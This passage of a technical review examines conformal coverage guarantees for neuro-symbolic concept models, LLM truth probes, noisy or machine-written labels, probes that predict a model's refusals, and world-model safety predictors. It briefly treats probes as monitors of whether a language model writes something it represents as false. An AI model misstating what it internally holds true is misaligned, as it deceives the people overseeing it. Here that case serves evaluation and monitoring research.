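Bortolotti and colleagues mention conditional independence between concepts as an assumption of this construction, but the union bound doesn't need it. If errors are independent, 20 detectors with 99.5% coverage each give about 90.5% coverage for the whole list (0.995²⁰), close to the 90% that the bound guarantees. The bound is stricter than necessary when errors occur together. If all 20 detectors fail on the same blurred images, 90% coverage for each already gives 90% for the whole list.

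### The coverage floor after revision

Suppose the original sum set misses the true sum with probability at most α, and the original digit set misses the true pair with probability at most β. If both sets contain the true answers, the revision keeps those answers, because the true digits add up to the true sum. The revised sets can therefore miss a true answer only if at least one original set did, which has probability at most α + β. Coverage is thus at least 1 − α − β for both the concepts and the labels.

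If two sets each have 90% coverage, coverage after revision is therefore at least 80%. A team that needs 90% after revision can calibrate both sets at 95%, but the sets will then be larger before revision.

The revision reduces coverage more for the concepts than for the labels. If the sum set omits the true sum, the revision always removes the true pair, because that pair has no other sum. But if the digit set omits the true pair, the revision can still keep the true sum, as long as a wrong pair in the set adds up to it. For the 7 and the 5, the pair (6, 6) would be enough to keep 12.

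The argument relies on two properties of the rules. Deductive soundness means that the true concepts lead only to the true label. Abductive soundness means that the true concepts are among those the rules allow for the true label. Deductive soundness implies abductive soundness, and the rules of addition have both properties. Deductive soundness is essentially the condition missing from unSENN's label theorem.

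Real rules are often incomplete. For RIVAL-10, the data set of everyday objects, Bortolotti and colleagues deliberately wrote rules that use seven attributes, such as wheels, wings and hair, and cannot separate dogs from horses or cars from trucks. These four classes make up about 40% of the images. Picking one label for each tie gets about half of those images wrong, so even when the rules are applied to the true concepts, they give the true label for only 80% of images.

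In general, label coverage is at least (1 − β)δ − α, where δ is the probability that deduction recovers the true label when the concept set contains the true concepts. On RIVAL-10, this lower bound is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62. Concept coverage is still at least 0.80, because the true attributes are always compatible with the true label. A team with incomplete rules has to estimate δ from labelled data, so its lower bound for label coverage is only as certain as that estimate.

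COCOCO's observed label coverage on RIVAL-10 was 0.89, well above the floor of 0.62. The paper compares that floor with 0.80, but 0.80 is the accuracy of the plain classifier. The 0.89 also conflicts with another result. Deduction alone, applied to the same concept sets, gave label sets that contained the true label for only 74% of images. The revised label set is the overlap of the deduced and calibrated sets, so it cannot contain the true label more often than the deduced set does.

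The likely explanation is that the revision kept both labels in a tie, while the deduction-only baseline kept one. If so, the incomplete rules did not reduce coverage, and the coverage floor for the revised labels was actually 0.80. Keeping every label the rules allow also seems better for a safety case because the guarantee no longer depends on δ, although the label sets get larger.

### How much the sets shrink

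In the chest X-ray task, the concepts are four findings: fracture, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), airspace opacity, and nodule or mass. The label is the number of findings present, given as a severity code from "healthy" to "red". Bortolotti and colleagues invented this rule for the experiment, so the results are limited evidence about real triage. The table gives results for three tasks with a coverage target of 90% for both sets. All three tasks used DeepProbLog, a type of model that computes label probabilities from concept probabilities, and training included concept labels.

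| Task | Possible concept lists | Average concept set, before and after revision | Concept coverage, before and after | Label coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 16 | 5.30 → 2.90 | 0.91 → 0.83 | 0.88 |
| RIVAL-10 | 128 | 6.33 → 5.85 | 0.92 → 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Restaurant reviews | 1,024 | 75.06 → 53.49 | 0.90 → 0.83 | 0.87 |

On the X-rays, the average concept set shrank by almost half. Concept coverage fell to 0.83, below the nominal 0.90 but above the floor of 0.80. The two original sets had coverages of 0.91 and 0.89, so if they had never failed on the same image, concept coverage would have been about 0.91 + 0.89 − 1 = 0.80, which matches the floor. It was 3 percentage points higher because both sets failed on some of the same images.

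The sets are smaller partly because of this lower coverage. A team could also shrink the unrevised sets without any rules by accepting 83% coverage. Bortolotti and colleagues compare the methods at the same target coverage, not the same achieved coverage, so the fall from 5.30 to 2.90 overstates what the rules contribute.

On the restaurant reviews, 53 candidate lists are still far too many for a person to use. When the model was trained without concept labels, coverage was 92%, so the guarantee held, but the sets were nearly useless because they averaged 670 of the 1,024 candidate lists.

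### E-values and a cap on set size

An e-value is the observed value of a nonnegative random quantity whose expectation is at most 1. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Backward Conformal Prediction*, divide the nonconformity score of a candidate answer by the average of all the scores, including its own:

E = s_new / [(s₁ + … + sₙ + s_new)/(n + 1)]

If the n calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, the ratio of an example's score to the average score has the same expectation for each of them. The n + 1 ratios always add up to n + 1, so E, the new example's ratio, has expectation 1 for the true answer. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with expectation 1 is at least 1/β with probability at most β. The set of all answers with E below 1/β therefore has coverage of at least 1 − β. With β = 0.1, the set excludes only answers that score at least ten times the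 average. Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, which uses the order of the scores, this method uses their sizes.

For a list of k concepts, COCOCO's e-value version averages the k e-values. The average also has an expectation of at most 1, however strongly the concepts depend on each other, so one threshold of 1/β works for the whole list without dividing β by k. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that the guarantee does not weaken as the number of concepts grows.

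Adding concepts does not weaken the coverage guarantee, but it makes errors harder to exclude. With k = 20 and β = 0.1, a list might be wrong about one concept and fit the other nineteen perfectly, so that their e-values are zero. To exclude the list, the average e-value must reach 1/β = 10, so the remaining e-value must be at least 200. These e-values cannot exceed n + 1, so the method can never exclude this list with fewer than 199 calibration examples. The union bound also needs at least 199 examples in this case. Averaging does better than the union bound when several concepts fit badly, because their e-values add up.

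E-values also allow a team to choose the error level after seeing the data. A doctor might want at most five candidate lists and be willing to accept whatever coverage that allows. Ordinary conformal prediction needs α in advance, and *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that it cannot offer a guarantee when α depends on the observed data. With e-values, let α̃ be the level chosen. The set misses the true answer only if E ≥ 1/α̃, which is the same as 1/α̃ ≤ E. So the quantity that equals 1/α̃ when there is a miss and 0 otherwise is never larger than E, and its expectation is at most 1:

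E[P(miss | α̃)/α̃] ≤ 1

This inequality holds for any way of choosing α̃, a property that *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls post-hoc validity. But it is weaker than a guarantee that each set's error is at most the level chosen for it. It doesn't even imply that the overall miss rate is at most the average α̃. Suppose the procedure chooses 0.05 for half of all inputs and 0.35 for the other half, an average of 0.20. The inequality would allow no misses in the first half and a 70% miss rate in the second, for an overall miss rate of 35%.

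Gauthier and colleagues therefore describe coverage of 1 − E[α̃] as an approximation that is good when α̃ varies little, and they give an exact alternative in an appendix. COCOCO's theorem for e-values assumes the approximate bound, so its guarantee is also approximate whenever the level depends on the data.

Gauthier and colleagues limit the size of every set, while COCOCO limits the average size over the test inputs. With COCOCO, a doctor who asked for five candidates could therefore get nine for a difficult image.

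On the chest X-rays, Bortolotti and colleagues capped the sets at two labels and five concept lists. The sets averaged 1.80 labels and 3.57 concept lists, and observed coverage was 0.91 for labels and 0.89 for concepts. The paper compares these coverage figures with theoretical targets of 0.82 and 0.77, but those targets apply to the sets before revision. For the revised sets, the paper's theorem subtracts both error levels, which gives a floor of 1 − 0.18 − 0.23 = 0.59, plus a small correction for images on which both sets fail. A safety case could cite about 59% as the guarantee but would have to present the 89% as a test result.

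### Right labels from wrong concepts

Suppose a car has to stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A model that systematically confuses the two still makes the right decision every time. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) uses this example to explain reasoning shortcuts, in which a model predicts labels accurately, and in line with the rules, from the wrong concepts. The error becomes dangerous when the two concepts require different actions, for instance if engineers reuse the detectors in an ambulance that may pass red lights but must still stop for pedestrians.

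Shortcuts arise because neuro-symbolic models often learn only from labels. If several ways of assigning concepts to inputs produce the same labels, training does not favour the correct one. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that labels alone are not enough, in general, to identify the correct concepts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the rules. For example, if the digits run from 0 to 3 and every training pair adds up to 3, replacing each digit d with 3 − d leaves every sum unchanged.

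MNIST-EvenOdd is a version of the addition task that researchers designed to induce shortcuts. Its training pairs are restricted to eight sums:

- 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8
- 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9

Each pair has one digit below 5 and one digit of 5 or more. A model could therefore get every sum right while misreading every digit, by adding 5 to each low digit and subtracting 5 from each high one. For example, it would read 0 and 6 as 5 and 1, which also add up to 6.

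Bortolotti and colleagues trained two types of model on this task without digit labels. A Logic Tensor Network, which applies the rules with fuzzy logic, correctly predicted 94% of the sums but none of the digit pairs. DeepProbLog correctly predicted 72% of the sums and 13% of the pairs.

This problem was not visible in the label sets, which contained an average of one sum with 94% coverage for the Logic Tensor Network, and 1.55 sums with 90% coverage for DeepProbLog. Anyone who based a safety case only on label coverage would report a small and accurate prediction set for a model that had misread every pair of digits.

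The concept sets, by contrast, contained all 100 possible pairs for both models, because they were calibrated on the true digits. The models gave the true digits such low probabilities that a threshold loose enough to include them also included every other digit. In the ordinary addition task, where training includes every combination of digits, which rules out these shortcuts, DeepProbLog's concept sets contained one pair on average.

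When calibration uses true concept labels, the size of the prediction sets can thus reveal a shortcut. The labels must be accurate, because any noise in them carries over to the guarantee, but a small number can be enough. The calibration set for MNIST-EvenOdd had only about 190 pairs. However, simply measuring concept accuracy with the same labels would also have revealed the problem.

Set size is also a less reliable sign of a shortcut than concept accuracy. A model that always ranked the true digit second would predict no digits correctly but could still produce small sets with good coverage. In another task, where the label is only whether the sum is odd or even, DeepProbLog predicted 99% of the labels but only 3% of the digit pairs correctly. Its concept sets contained 47 pairs on average, but their size varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37 across ten training runs. Large sets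 can also come from an ordinary weak detector, so they don't prove that a model has learned a shortcut.

On MNIST-EvenOdd, COCOCO's revision reduced DeepProbLog's concept sets from 100 pairs to 12.13, with 90% coverage. This is the largest reduction in the main results, but the concept detector contributed nothing to it. The original sets contained every pair, so the revised sets contained all the pairs compatible with the label set. Abduction from the labels alone gave the same size and coverage.

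For the Logic Tensor Network, the revised sets contained 8.05 pairs on average, which is about the number expected from counting the digit pairs that produce each sum. Nine pairs of digits add up to 10, seven add up to 6, and seven add up to 12. If the eight training sums are equally common, the average is eight pairs per sum.

The model identified the sum, and applying the rules then reduced the 100 possibilities to the 8 that give that sum. A user who saw only the revised sets might conclude that the model had used the images to rule out the other 92. The revision also removes the clearest sign of the shortcut. Safety cases that use such a method should therefore report concept accuracy and the size of the concept sets before revision.

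For these coverage results, Bortolotti and colleagues used 20% of each test set for calibration and the other 80% for evaluation, so they did not test distribution shift. In one experiment, the calibration data had also influenced model selection. Coverage stayed above its targets, but the inputs still came from the same source.

An obvious way to test MNIST-EvenOdd under distribution shift is to use pairs with one even and one odd digit. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) notes that shortcuts harm performance outside the training distribution. A model that shifts digits by 5 would classify 0 and 1 as 5 and 6, and predict a sum of 11. These predictions follow the rules of addition, so COCOCO would still return digits and sums that agree with each other. But the label set, calibrated only on the original pairs, could easily omit the true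 sum of 1, and COCOCO's revision would then remove the true digits as well.

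## Truth probes in language models and the labels they are calibrated on

Calibrating on the true digits exposed the shortcut in the addition task, and those digits were easy to label. Labeling is harder for truth probes. People usually build them to find out what a language model represents as true, which may differ from what it writes. But the calibration labels come from atlases, drug databases and dictionaries, so a coverage guarantee for such a probe applies to what those reference works contain.

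Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, raise this problem and try to address it with a probe called sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning). The probe uses a model's activations to classify a statement as true, false or neither, where "neither" means that the model has too little information to support the statement or its negation. A conformal step then determines whether the probe gives an answer.

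### From tokens to a three-way answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes separate activations for each one. Most earlier truth probes use only the last token's activations. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use every token's activations, because the word "Latvia" determines whether "The city of Riga is in Latvia" is true, and the signal may be lost by the full stop.

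The training labels apply to whole statements, so the method must identify which tokens matter. It builds the probe for "true" in three stages, using true statements as positive examples and all others as negative.

1. It fits a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. Every token in a negative statement should score −1 or less. In a positive statement, only the average is constrained. If one token out of ten scores +1 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.8, so a ten-token statement needs an average of at least −0.8. The classifier can violate these limits at a penalty.
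2. It scores every token in the positive statements with this classifier. Tokens in the top fraction, whose size the researchers choose, become positive examples if they also belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia". All other tokens become negative examples.
3. It trains an ordinary support vector machine on the relabelled tokens, ignoring which statement each came from.

The same procedure produces two more probes, one that separates "false" from everything else and one that separates "neither" from everything else. A softmax regression turns the three probes' scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Because the probes are separate, the directions for "true" and "false" in the activations don't have to be exact opposites, and in the experiments they were not.

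### When the probe abstains

The nonconformity score compares a candidate answer's probability with the highest probability among the other answers:

s(x, y) = [1 − (p_y − highest other probability)]/2

With probabilities of 0.7 for true, 0.2 for false and 0.1 for neither, the scores are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.80, respectively. The method calibrates at α = 0.1, and the probe abstains unless the prediction set contains exactly one answer.

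The formula largely determines how the probe abstains. The most probable answer scores at most 0.5, and the other two score at least 0.5. The calibration presumably pools all three classes, since its guarantee is marginal. As with the two-answer detectors in the first section, a probe that is right clearly more often than the 90% target then gets a threshold below 0.5 and returns one answer or none. A less accurate probe gets a threshold of at least 0.5 and abstains only when several answers remain.

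With this score, a set is empty when the top two probabilities are close together. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad interpret an empty set as a sign that a statement is too unusual to classify. But a statement unlike anything in the calibration data can still produce a large gap between the two probabilities, and the probe then gives a confident answer.

The paper's own baselines show this problem. The researchers took three existing probes that separate only true from false, added conformal prediction, and counted every abstention as "neither". These probes abstain only in a band around the boundary between true and false. When one of them was tested on Llama-3-8B with statements about cities, most of the "neither" statements fell outside that band, so the probe labeled them true or false. The paper concludes that the probe relies on spurious proxies for truth. That may be correct, but the test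 doesn't establish it, because conformal prediction gives no guarantee for a class missing from the calibration data. sAwMIL also had an advantage in this comparison, since its training included "neither" statements.

### Accuracy and transfer between data sets

The researchers tested 16 open models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters, all released in 2024, on three data sets of simple statements:

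- City Locations has 7,252 statements, such as "The city of Mâcon is located in France".
- Medical Indications has 6,903 statements about which drugs treat which conditions.
- Word Definitions has 8,500 statements about synonyms and categories.

The researchers used about 19% of each data set for calibration and 25% for testing. Each pair, such as a city and a country, appears in both plain and negated statements, which the researchers kept together when splitting the data. This prevents leakage, but it means the 1,398 calibration statements about cities cover fewer than 1,398 separate facts. Choosing one statement at random for each pair would fit the exchangeability assumption better.

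The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), averaged over the 16 models. An MCC of 1 means perfect classification and 0 means guessing. The first four columns of results include every test statement, and the fourth is the average over the two data sets not used for training. The last column gives the same average for only the statements that the conformal version answered.

| Trained on | City | Medical | Words | Other two, all statements | Other two, answered only |
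|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 0.963 | 0.624 | 0.633 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Medical Indications | 0.818 | 0.790 | 0.698 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Word Definitions | 0.896 | 0.723 | 0.868 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

An MCC of 0.963 on the city statements corresponds to an accuracy of about 98% if the probe predicts each class about as often as it occurs. At a 90% target, the threshold is then below 0.5, and coverage should be close to 90%. The other 10% of sets omit the true label. Wrong answers can account for only about 2 of those 10 percentage points, so the probe should abstain on roughly 8–10% of the statements. On the medical statements, accuracy is about 87%, so at least 3% of the sets must contain more than one answer to reach 90% coverage, and probably many more do. These estimates are derived from the method, not measured.

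The guarantee does not extend to transfer, because statements about drugs are not exchangeable with statements about cities. Abstaining removes many errors, raising the average for the city-trained probe from 0.63 to 0.82. But Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad discuss these averages without mentioning the share of statements answered, and a probe could reach 0.82 by answering most of the statements or only the easiest few. The transfer results are also somewhat optimistic because they use the best layer for each combination of model and test data. A team deploying the probe would have to choose the layer beforehand.

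### What the reference works say and what the model represents

A truth label describes the world, so it stays the same whatever a model has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo", whose label is "false". A model that never encountered Bissau in training represents the statement as neither true nor false, and a model with bad training data might represent it as true.

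Let δ be the share of statements for which the label differs from what the model represents. A prediction set can miss the model's state only if it misses the label or if the two differ, so

P(the set misses the model's state) ≤ α + δ

Suppose a model represents 850 of 1,000 statements as the reference works do, has no information about 120, and represents the other 30 with the opposite truth value. The labels then differ from the model's state on 15% of the statements (δ = 15%), so a probe with 90% coverage of the labels is only guaranteed to cover the model's state 75% of the time. Nobody can calculate this bound for a real model, because δ depends on the state the probe is supposed to detect.

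Calibration can favour a detector that ignores the model over a probe that reads the model's state perfectly. For this model, such a probe would match the labels for only 850 statements, or 85%, so it would have to return larger sets to reach a 90% target. A detector that looked up each statement in an atlas would match more of the labels and could reach the target with smaller sets.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad address this by adding statements for which they can be fairly sure what the model has learned. They generate names from the letter patterns of real ones, then use databases and web searches to remove any that exist. One statement made this way is "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". No model can have learned where Staakess is, so the label "neither" almost certainly matches the model's state.

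This solves the problem for the invented names but not for the real ones. The Bissau statement is still labeled "false", whether or not the model has learned the relevant fact. A probe that correctly detects that a model has no information about a real drug therefore counts as wrong under these labels. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing cities with at least 30,000 inhabitants and dropping drugs whose names don't appear in large text collections, but they didn't check which of the remaining facts each of the 16 models had learned.

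Because the names are invented, the "neither" probe could also have learned to recognise unfamiliar strings of letters rather than gaps in the model's knowledge. A claim about what the mayor of Riga ate for breakfast yesterday would distinguish these explanations, because its words are familiar but the answer cannot be in the model's training data. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that the invented statements need further validation and suggest using facts from after a model's training period.

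They do have some evidence that the probe picks up something the model uses. When they shifted the activations along the direction for "true", the effect on the probability of the correct continuation differed significantly from the effect on a random one in 41 of 48 combinations of model and data set, compared with 24 for the simplest baseline. However, the test counts significant effects in either direction, so a shift towards "true" could make the correct answer less likely and still count as a success. The test also relies on the same reference works to identify the correct continuation. The result suggests that the direction affects the model's output, but it gives no estimate of δ.

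### When calibration labels contain mistakes

The same inequality applies to labeling errors. If annotators mislabel a share ε of cases, a prediction set calibrated on their labels misses the correct label with probability at most α + ε.

This is a worst case, and random mistakes usually have the opposite effect. A random wrong label tends to fit the input badly, so its high nonconformity score pushes the threshold up. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and all of them score higher than the correct ones. The 90th percentile of all scores is then the 94.7th percentile of the correct ones (0.90/0.95), so coverage of the correct labels rises to about 95%.

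Einbinder, Bates and colleagues found this pattern in practice in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (2022). They calibrated an image classifier on one annotator's labels, which differed from the majority label of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of the images. With a 90% target, coverage of the majority label was about 93%. In a simulation with ten classes and 5% random errors, coverage was about 94% for an ideal classifier.

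Einbinder and colleagues' proofs need stronger conditions than the usual conformal theorem. For one common score, the label errors must be uniformly random and the classifier must rank the answers in the same order as the true probabilities of the noisy labels. An ordinary probe won't rank them correctly for every input. Einbinder and colleagues also prove that for any nontrivial noise, there is some score function for which the noisy labels reduce coverage. In their simulation, coverage fell when the errors relabeled rare classes as common ones. They note that this can happen in medicine when annotators mark abnormal cases as normal.

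They also offer a correction for noise of a known maximum size, but the formula in the 2022 version has the wrong sign. It raises the error level from α to about α + ε, which makes the sets smaller. Lowering the level to α − ε guarantees 1 − α coverage of the correct labels by the inequality above, provided ε is less than α.

For a detector of harmful requests, the kind of labelling mistake matters more than the number of mistakes. The rule in the first section flags every request whose output is at least the 10th smallest among 199 labelled positives, to keep the miss rate at or below 5%. If ten of those positives are actually harmless requests with very low outputs, the threshold drops to one of their outputs. The detector then misses very few harmful requests but raises many false alarms.

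Suppose instead that the annotators overlook 20% of harmful requests because the wording is subtle, so these requests never enter the set of positives. If the detector learned from the same annotators, it may give all of them low scores. It would then miss 5% of the 80% that annotators recognise and all of the remaining 20%, for a total miss rate of 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.20 = 24%, while the calibration data would still indicate 5%.

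Later methods correct for some kinds of label noise. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) introduces prediction sets that adapt to random labelling errors and are less needlessly conservative than the standard method's. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a method that removes the effect of noise when a system updates its threshold over time, but only if the errors are uniform and their rate is known. Errors from a blind spot that all the annotators share are not uniform, and their rate is hard to learn without better annotators.

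### When experts disagree

Annotators can disagree about some concepts without any of them being clearly mistaken. If three out of five reviewers call a request harmful, a majority vote records it as harmful and discards the disagreement. Stutz, Roy and colleagues point out in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) that the usual guarantee then applies to the majority label. For this request, the set {harmful} contains the majority label, but it contains a randomly chosen reviewer's label only 60% of the time.

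In a case study of skin conditions, dermatologists often disagreed about the diagnosis. Researchers calibrated prediction sets on voted labels for 72% coverage, but coverage measured against the dermatologists' annotations fell short by 10% on average. More annotators would not necessarily help, because some disagreements persist however many experts give an opinion.

Stutz and colleagues therefore keep the distribution of opinions. For the request above, they would draw "harmful" with 60% probability and "harmless" with 40%, and calibrate on the drawn labels. With one draw per calibration example, the usual guarantee applies to a label drawn the same way for a new input. Several draws per example make the result less dependent on chance, but labels drawn for the same input are not exchangeable with the label of a new one. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* explains that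 the guarantee is then 1 − 2α, so a team that wants 90% has to calibrate at 95%. The paper proposes averaging e-values instead.

The guarantee still concerns what these experts would conclude. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee coverage of the true condition without ever observing it. The distribution of reviewers' opinions might be the most sensible target for harmfulness, which depends partly on judgement, but for a patient's disease it is a substitute for a test that doctors couldn't perform.

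### Labels written by a language model

Human labels are expensive, so many teams have a language model write them. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) applies conformal thresholds to such labels to reduce the risk of hallucinated concepts. A language model first lists typical features of each class, such as goldfish. An object detector then looks for each feature in an image and gives every match a confidence between 0 and 1. The method keeps the concepts whose confidence is at least the threshold 1 − λ and uses them to train a concept bottleneck model.

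To choose λ, Li and Huai use conformal risk control, the method from the first section for bounding an average loss. They bound three losses:

- The discriminability loss is lower when the kept concepts have a higher total similarity to the image, relative to the concepts of all other classes.
- The coverage loss is lower when every candidate concept for the class is close in meaning to one of the kept concepts. This has nothing to do with coverage of a true answer.
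- The diversity loss is lower when the kept concepts differ more from each other in total.

None of these three losses measures whether a concept is present in the image. Calibration uses no human concept labels, so the method has nothing to check the annotations against. Adding a concept also never raises the losses. If a goldfish's tail is hidden behind a plant, keeping "fan-shaped tail" would be a mistake, but it would raise none of the losses and would normally reduce at least one. Stricter limits on the losses lead to a larger λ, which makes the method accept lower-confidence matches. The bounds therefore limit how much the annotations leave out, but not hallucination, which was the stated concern.

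With the loss as printed, the discriminability bound also fails at some levels between 0 and 1, although the paper's theorem states it for all of them. The loss is 1 minus the ratio of the kept concepts' total similarity to the total for all other classes. With 100 classes of similar size and roughly equal similarities, that ratio is at most about 1/99, so the loss is always close to 0.99. If a user asks for an average loss of at most 0.5, no threshold can achieve it, and the method then accepts every detected concept.

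Bounding hallucinations would require a loss such as the share of kept concepts that are absent from the image, and people would have to check the concepts in a sample of images. This loss can rise or fall as λ changes, so controlling it requires an extension of conformal risk control to non-monotonic losses.

A small human audit can also correct a guarantee based on machine labels. Suppose people check 300 randomly chosen labels and disagree with 6. With 95% confidence, the overall disagreement rate is below about 4%. If the rate is below 4%, calibrating on the machine labels at α = 6% gives at least 90% coverage of the human labels.

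For a rare concept, the audit has to sample the positives separately. If 1% of requests are harmful, a disagreement rate of 0.5% could mean that the language model labels half of the harmful requests as harmless.

### Predicting what the model will do

A team can avoid disputed labels by training a probe to predict the model's observable behaviour. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) ran the 2024 model Llama 3.1-8B on a large number of prompts and recorded behaviours such as its final answer or whether it refused. They then trained linear probes to predict these behaviours from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A program could read most of the labels directly from the output, so no annotator had to decide what was true.

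The probe makes a prediction only if its highest probability reaches a threshold. Ashok and May choose the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the predictions it makes on a validation set are correct. They describe this as conformal prediction with a provable guarantee, but the rule differs from split conformal prediction. The theorem they cite doesn't apply to it, because the theorem bounds errors over all inputs and the rule concerns only the inputs that the probe answers.

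A probe can also pass the rule by luck. A probe whose true accuracy is 75% gets at least 18 of 20 predictions right about 9% of the time, and trying many thresholds raises that chance. To support a claim of 90% accuracy with 95% confidence, a team could fix the threshold first and then test it on fresh cases. If the probe makes no errors, 29 answered cases are enough.

On eight multiple-choice data sets, which the researchers reduced to two options per question, the probes made predictions for 37% of cases on average. They predicted whether the model would refuse or decline to answer for 83% of a set of malicious and benign requests, and for 44% and just over 15% of two question sets that included unanswerable questions. More than 90% of these predictions were correct. When the probes predicted whether the model would follow a required output format, accuracy on one data set was 84%, below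 the target. The probes could predict low confidence in only about 4% of cases, and for one of the two confidence measures the researchers had already removed the middle half of the data.

A safety case would need to distinguish the two kinds of error in predicting refusals. Predicting that a model will comply when it will refuse does little harm, but the opposite error could let a harmful response through. When harmful responses are rare, overall accuracy can be high despite such errors.

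Ashok and May also used the probes to save computation, by returning the predicted answer instead of letting the model reason step by step. Across 27 data sets, this reduced computation by 65% on average, and accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points. To test the probes under distribution shift, they trained and calibrated them on every data set for the same task, either multiple-choice questions or sentiment analysis, except the one being tested. Computation fell by 81% and accuracy by 2.3 points on average. The two averages cover different collections of data, but the larger saving suggests that the probes did not leave more inputs to step-by-step reasoning when the data were unfamiliar.

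The loss of accuracy also understates how often the probes mispredicted the model's answers. On a two-option question, mispredicting the model's answer can produce the correct one if the model would have answered incorrectly. Ashok and May found that the probes' mistakes tended to fall on questions that were also difficult for the model, and accuracy rose on several data sets.

A probe that predicts a model's recorded behaviour would not distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. If the model represents a statement as true but writes that it is false, the label is still "false". A new version of the model would also require new labels if its activations and behaviour changed.

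Ashok and May used probes to predict one property that depends on the world, namely whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. The probes did little better than chance. The researchers argue that a linear probe can use only knowledge already in the activations, and that when a model doesn't know the right answer, nothing in its activations marks its answer as wrong.

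## Calibrated safety predictions from the latent states of world models

Ashok and May trained probes to predict what a language model was about to write. A detector can also use a robot's internal state to predict whether the robot will be safe a few seconds later. Here the internal state comes from a world model, a network that encodes observations such as camera images into a latent state, predicts how that state will change, and usually decodes the predicted state into images. The latent state is a short list of numbers called latent variables.

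Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2023), in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, tested such predictors on two simulated robots. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, added newer world models and a physical car. In both papers, a neural network steers the robot from camera images, so a conventional safety check has no estimate of position or speed to use. Both attach a conformal bound to the predicted probability of safety. The bound is valid, but it applies to the average error over a group of recorded examples, not to the probability of safety in the robot's current situation.

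### From camera frames to a probability

The racing-car predictor uses the last 15 frames to estimate the probability that the car will be on the track k frames later. With a world model, this takes four steps.

1. An encoder compresses each frame, which has 4,096 pixels, into 32 latent variables.
2. A forecaster predicts the latent state k frames ahead.
3. A decoder turns the predicted state into an image, and an evaluator, which is an image classifier, scores the image as safe or unsafe.
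4. A calibrator rescales the score to match how often such cases turned out safe in held-out data.

Mao and colleagues call this a composite predictor. They compare it with monolithic predictors, which predict "safe" or "unsafe" from past frames, or their latent states, without an intermediate forecast. One of the other two robots is the cart pole, a simulated cart that balances a pole and is safe while the pole is within 6° of vertical. The other is the Donkey Car, a small physical racing car that is safe in the right-hand lane.

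The labels define "safe" at a single moment, so a car that leaves the track at frame 40 and is back by frame 60 counts as safe at k = 60. The introduction to the 2025 paper describes a stricter goal, which is staying on the track for the next k frames. A safety case that relies on the stricter claim would have to use labels for the whole period.

### What the bound covers

For the racing car, with an error level of 5%, the conformal step works as follows.

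1. Divide the validation examples into 10 equally large bins by predicted probability.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from one bin at random, with replacement, and compute the gap between their average predicted probability and the share that turned out safe.
3. Repeat this 200 times and take the 191st smallest gap as the bin's bound, c, since ⌈201 × 0.95⌉ = 191.

The theorem guarantees that another 1,000 examples drawn from the same bin will have a gap of at most c with probability at least 95%. The usual rank argument applies because all the draws come from the same bin in the same way. But the new draw reuses the recorded examples, so the theorem doesn't cover new drives.

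Suppose a bin holds 20 examples, all predicted safe with probability 1 and all actually safe. Every gap is zero, so c is zero, however many times the procedure draws from the bin. But with only 20 outcomes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate of unsafe outcomes is about 14%.

The racing car's bins are much larger, at 6,000 examples each, so this error should be small if the examples are independent. An ordinary confidence interval would apply directly to new examples. If the bin edges are fixed beforehand, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true safety rate within 0.018 of the observed rate with 95% confidence. The 2025 paper assumes that every example comes from a separate run. If several came from the same run, their frames could overlap, and this interval would be too narrow.

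The bound c also depends on the size of each draw, which the researchers choose. For a perfectly calibrated bin in which half the outcomes are safe, draws of 1,000 give a bound of about 0.03, while draws of 100, the size used for the cart pole, give about 0.10.

*How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2024), the conference version of the 2023 paper, gives an incorrect formula for the rank, ⌈(M/2 + 1)(1 − α)⌉ for M draws. With 200 draws, this selects the 96th smallest gap, which guarantees only about 48% coverage. The 2023 and 2025 papers have the correct formula.

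The papers then extend each individual prediction by c in both directions and describe the result as an interval that contains the true probability of safety, which doesn't follow from a bound on averages. Suppose a bin contains predictions of 0.9, half from straight stretches where the car is always safe and half from bends where it is safe 80% of the time. The average prediction is exactly right and c can be as small as 0.03, but the interval from 0.87 to 0.93 misses the true probability in every case.

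Still, the bounds worked well for averages on test data. In 2025, Mao and colleagues found that they contained 96.2% of the calibration errors for the racing car (average bound 0.092), 96.1% for the cart pole (0.041) and 98.5% for the Donkey Car (0.063). This is evidence that the averages carry over to other examples from the same source, which the theorem doesn't establish. However, the plotted results are for a monolithic predictor predicting 18 frames ahead, and many of the paper's other experiments use much longer horizons.

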